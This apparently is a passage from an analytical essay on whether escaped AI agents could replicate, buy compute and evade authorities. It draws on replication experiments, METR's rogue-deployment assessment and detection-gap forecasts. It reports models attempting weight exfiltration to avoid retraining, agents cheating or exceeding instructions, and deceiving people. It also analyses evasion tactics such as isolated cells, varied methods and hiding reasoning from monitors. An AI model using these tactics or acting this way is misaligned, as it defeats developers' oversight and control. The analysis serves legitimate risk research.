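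METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had already defined the abilities needed for the middle steps, which it calls autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI system has these abilities to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself. The definition excludes stealing the weights because they could instead be leaked or stolen by a person.

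Other accounts also assume that the agents can hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that spreads across the world's infrastructure, conceals its operations and resists shutdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes copies running in scattered data centres and supporting themselves by theft, as North Korea's hackers do. It warns that one powerful system on the loose might be enough for people to lose control permanently.

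METR made the assumption because it expected rogue agents to spread over many separate clusters of machines. It concluded that the authorities would probably fail to find most of these clusters if the agents competently used known methods of staying anonymous. This conclusion depends on how well the agents can hide, which METR examined in 2026.

METR nonetheless gave the scenario lower priority than other threats. A good argument for that ranking is that surviving in hiding is much easier than causing a catastrophe from there. Even people who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate don't necessarily expect them to control 5% of the world's AI chips or compete with a well-funded company. The agents would probably need much greater abilities or resources to take over. A misaligned model that stayed inside an AI company might do more damage than rogue agents would, using the access its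 developer gave it.

### Can anyone police the sale of computing power?

The second step has caused the most disagreement. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from May 2024, argues that a population of agents can grow once an agent earns more than its chips cost to rent. It compares such a population to an endemic virus and calls for an international treaty before models reach that point.

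Critics in the debate that followed thought governments could cut off the supply of chips. They conceded that it's hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing. They also argued that more agents would do more work, and so leave more evidence, and that rogue agents would spend much of their effort avoiding discovery, while lawful companies could build data centres openly.

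Defenders of the threat model replied that sellers often don't check who is buying. The week before, one participant had rented three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without any identity check. Many gaming chips are also already privately owned, and a strict rule in one country would do little if others didn't follow. The defenders pointed out that police forces have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks completely, even with great effort.

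The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The defenders agreed that governments could limit the size of a rogue population and probably keep it from using most of the chip supply, with more success as controls improved. They claimed only that some of the population would survive. Survival is enough to make it a persistent nuisance, but the fifth step requires the population to keep growing.

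### Four meanings of "undetected"

The claim that a rogue agent could go undetected may mean any of four things, and the threat model doesn't depend on all of them.

| Claim | What it means | Does the threat model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The escape is unnoticed | The developer doesn't know that a copy of the weights has left | No |
| The agent's existence is unknown | Nobody knows that such an agent is running anywhere | No, though it helps a small population |
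| Its machines cannot be located | Investigators know about the agent but not where it runs | Yes, for enough of the machines, unless the last claim holds |
| It is found but not stopped | Investigators know where it runs, but nobody shuts it down | Only if investigators can locate the machines |

For the threat model to hold, agents must multiply faster than the authorities remove them, either because the authorities can't find the machines or can't act on what they find. An unnoticed escape gives the agents a head start, but the remaining steps could still follow if a company announced on the first day that someone had stolen its model. The world could also know for years that rogue agents existed, as it does with criminal gangs, without being able to find them all.

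Defenders might find an agent and still fail to stop it, a possibility that gets less attention than it should. Participants in the forum debate asked what would happen if somebody told a cloud company that a rogue AI was running on its servers. The staff might not believe it, might not have the legal right to close a paying customer's account, or might face a human customer who wanted the agent to continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had full authority over their own systems but still let agents they had found continue.

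### What a large model needs to run

The size of a model limits where it can hide. A model needs enough memory to hold its weights, which is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB, so holding it requires at least 13 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each (1,000/80 = 12.5). The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice it would need two servers.

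Copying the weights also takes time. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, giving the developer many more chances to notice it.

The cost of renting GPUs matters more than the time needed to copy the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, sixteen H100s would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $29,000 to $46,000 a month. Each copy of the model would have to earn at least that much or steal the computing power.

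Earning money is still difficult for AI agents. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. Four runs of four days can't rule out slower ways of making money, and they provide little evidence about whether agents could make money through crime.

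Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Air and colleagues ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a single chip costing $1 to $2 an hour, or at most about $1,500 a month. The model would also fit on a gaming computer. A rogue population might therefore consist of weaker models that are easy to host, or strong ones that need hardware few places have.

### How long would agents stay hidden?

Suppose that the authorities have a 1% chance of discovering any given agent on any given day, and that they shut down every agent they discover. The 1% is an invented figure, but not an absurd one. It implies a median of 69 days before discovery, which lies between Mandiant's medians of 14 days for all intrusions and 122 for espionage. The chance that one agent is still hidden after *t* days is

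0.99ᵗ.

A single agent has a 74% chance of surviving for 30 days and a 3% chance of surviving for a year.

If there are 100 agents and each is discovered independently, the chance that all of them stay hidden for 30 days is 0.74¹⁰⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The authorities have a 63% chance of finding at least one on the first day. Yet on average 74 of the 100 are still running after a month, and the chance that at least one lasts the year is 92%. The authorities can therefore learn almost at once that a population exists while most of its agents keep running, which is why it's important to separate the second claim in the table from the third.

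Three changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

**A shared fingerprint.** Copies of a model have the same weights, and probably similar harnesses and habits. Capturing one might reveal a pattern in its traffic, payments or writing that leads to all the others. Let *c* be the chance that a capture reveals such a pattern. Each of the 100 agents has a 26% chance of being caught within 30 days, so the chance that nobody finds the pattern in that time is

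(1 − 0.26*c*)¹⁰⁰.

This is 27% if *c* is 5%, and about 0.5% if *c* is 20%. Even an unreliable way of using one agent to find the rest would probably eliminate the whole population within weeks.

**Growth.** If each agent creates *b* new ones a day and the authorities remove a share *d*, the expected population after *t* days is

*N*ₜ = *N*₀(1 + *b* − *d*)ᵗ.

With *d* at 1%, the population grows if agents copy themselves more often than once every 100 days, and shrinks otherwise. But a growing population also loses more agents. If each agent copies itself every 50 days, the original 100 become about 270 after 100 days, and the authorities capture around 170 in that time. If each capture had even a 5% chance of revealing a shared fingerprint, the chance that none of the 170 revealed it would be about one in 6,000.

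Agents might learn how others were caught and change their behaviour. If this halved the daily chance of discovery every month, more than half of the original agents would last a year, even with no growth in their numbers. Investigators can also learn, and if they instead doubled the daily chance of discovery every month, about one agent in a hundred would be left after four months.

| Assumption | Expected agents after 30 days | Expected agents after a year |
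|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% daily chance of discovery | 74 | 3 |
| The chance halves every month | 74 | 55 |
| The chance doubles every month | 74 | 0 |
| Each agent copies itself every 200 days | 86 | 16 |
| Each agent copies itself every 50 days | 135 | 3,800 |
| The first capture exposes all the others | 0 | 0 |

The range of results, from none to thousands, comes almost entirely from quantities that nobody has measured. Defenders of the threat model in the forum debate seem to have recognised the danger of a shared fingerprint, because they imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements. That would require agents built on the same weights to behave differently enough that one cell's mistake didn't expose the rest, with little contact between cells. But agents that rarely communicate have trouble learning from each other's capture.

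*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that a population could also improve through a process like natural selection, in which copies that are better at avoiding detection survive, multiply and replace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways that new copies inherit. Exact copies of the weights don't differ, but agents could pass on different instructions or harnesses. A commenter in the 2026 forum discussion *adaptive agentic worms are here* expects selection to become a serious concern if models learn continuously from experience. Someone in the same discussion argues that a hundred attacks like the one on Hugging Face would be noticed very fast if they targeted large companies. Agents that used crime to pay for their growth would be more likely to be discovered on any given day than agents doing quiet freelance work.

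### Can models copy themselves?

Models can now do the copying in the third step, at least under easy conditions. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model with direct access to the target machine copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, tested agents that also had to break in, by finding a weakness in a web application and obtaining login details. The agents then had to copy a model's weights and harness to the server and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

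| Model doing the work | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their scores measure skill at installing a model on a hacked server, not at escaping from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, the models improved rapidly between versions, and stronger ones have appeared since.

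The copies could also copy themselves. In the most realistic test, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to an agent on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. The three steps took two hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

The conditions were much easier than on the open internet. Each target had one simple weakness, no security software, and login details stored where the agent could reach them. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack, and every target had suitable AI chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with such chips.

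One worry is that defenders would be too slow, because one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies took a median of ten days to discover an intrusion. This comparison illustrates the difference in speed, but it can't be used to predict growth. If a single agent's population doubled every hour, it would reach 17 million in a day, but it would run out of vulnerable servers long before then. After that, its growth would depend on how quickly it could find or pay for new machines.

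The copying also leaves evidence. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual load on the chips, new programs serving a model, and network scanning. The Qwen model with 122 billion parameters takes up about 119 GB, which is a lot of data for a web server to receive unexpectedly. But such transfers are routine on machines that companies use for AI work. The agents also varied how they moved the files and set up the copies. They didn't do this to hide, but a rule that looked for one method would still have missed many of them.

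Researchers have also tested whether models try to replicate without instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests that give agents a reason to do so, such as keeping a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under this kind of operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% without that training.

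These results come from situations designed to provoke the behaviour. According to Air and colleagues, success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI company already has powerful computers, so an agent inside it could run there without permission before getting its weights out. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether such a deployment was possible at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and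 monitored the models.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The motive could be to finish an assigned task rather than to gain freedom. Agents given very hard tasks routinely cheated or exceeded their instructions to finish them, and 80,000 Hours points out that extra computing power would help with many tasks.

However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or made it withstand a determined effort to shut it down. A small deployment might have gone unnoticed for a while, but the company could have found and stopped it once an investigation began.

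Part of the evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misaligned model. Rein could get past the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thinks evading the monitors would be very hard for them. Rein estimated that a misaligned model taking enough actions to achieve anything meaningful would be discovered within days, or at most weeks. If that means a 10% chance of discovery each day, only 4% of such deployments would go undiscovered for a month.

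The agents were also poor at planning for secrecy. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. This weakens METR's 2024 argument for now, because agents that can't recognise a good plan for staying hidden are unlikely to be good at staying anonymous. A rogue population would face less monitoring than an agent inside Anthropic, but its members would need to avoid mistakes for much longer.

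Stealing the weights would have been harder than starting a deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but Meta was not known to have one.

METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and the companies could remove private information from the report. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly to protect its relationship with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

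A more serious limitation is the exercise's age, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat it in late 2026. The events at OpenAI that summer fit METR's conclusion that agents can't survive an active investigation fairly well, since agents lost their access to the package server once responders investigated properly. But that took more than a week, and the conclusion is only reassuring if somebody starts an investigation.

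### Will agents become harder to detect?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect a significant "detection gap" to open between attacks by agents and conventional ones. Conventional malware follows the same routine on every machine it infects. Once defenders have studied one case, a single update or signature can stop the rest. An agent can choose a different approach for each target, so a signature from one attack may be useless against the next.

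They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware Google found in 2025 that uses a language model to rewrite its own code every hour. Monitoring for unusual behaviour may also become less effective, because it relies on human intruders having consistent habits. Companies are adding more approved agents that use the same tools, which makes an intruding agent's activity look more normal. If skilled attacks become cheap enough to run against thousands of organisations at once, security teams will no longer be able to reserve careful investigation for a few serious cases.

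This forecast is about attackers' agents, but most of it also applies to rogue ones. Some of the experiments already support it. The detectors tested on laptops and network traffic did worst on unfamiliar services, tasks and harnesses, which is the variation Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect.

The argument is weaker for features that stay the same across attacks. An agent can rewrite its code every hour, but it can't easily change the model it runs on. In the honeypot experiments, a classifier still recognised most models by their writing when they had instructions to conceal their identity. A rogue population would consist of copies of one model, so its members would be more likely to share a fingerprint than unrelated criminals using different models. Every copy of a large model also needs the same amount of memory and electricity, however much it varies its attacks.

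Mittelsteadt and colleagues also argue that small improvements in detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, because an agent that fails has to try again, and each attempt may give it away. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *s*, and defenders detect a failed attempt with probability *q*. The chance of getting through one stage before being detected is

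*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

With *s* at 10% and *q* at 1%, the chance of completing each stage is 92%, and the chance of completing all five is 65%. Raising *q* to 5% cuts the chance of completing all five to 16%. The same reasoning applies to a rogue population, which would have to repeat these stages for each machine it hacked. But a more capable agent would fail less often. If *s* rose to 50%, the chance of completing all five stages would be 78% even with *q* at 5%. The gap could therefore widen because agents make fewer mistakes, even if they get no better at hiding.

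### Has a frontier model escaped?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed that a frontier model has copied its own weights out of its developer's control. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, including one at the AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities to deceive people. Moody describes unauthorized online actions in these cases, but no theft of weights. METR wrote in its progress report that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

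An escape that nobody noticed would leave the same public record as no escape. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large population of escaped agents than against a small one. A single agent with a 1% daily chance of discovery could easily go unnoticed for months. In a population of 100 such agents, some would almost certainly be found within a week, but the people who found them might mistake them for ordinary intruders. If investigators recognised one in 20 captured agents as an escaped model, there would be a 27% chance that nobody knew about the population after a month, and less than a 1% chance after a year.
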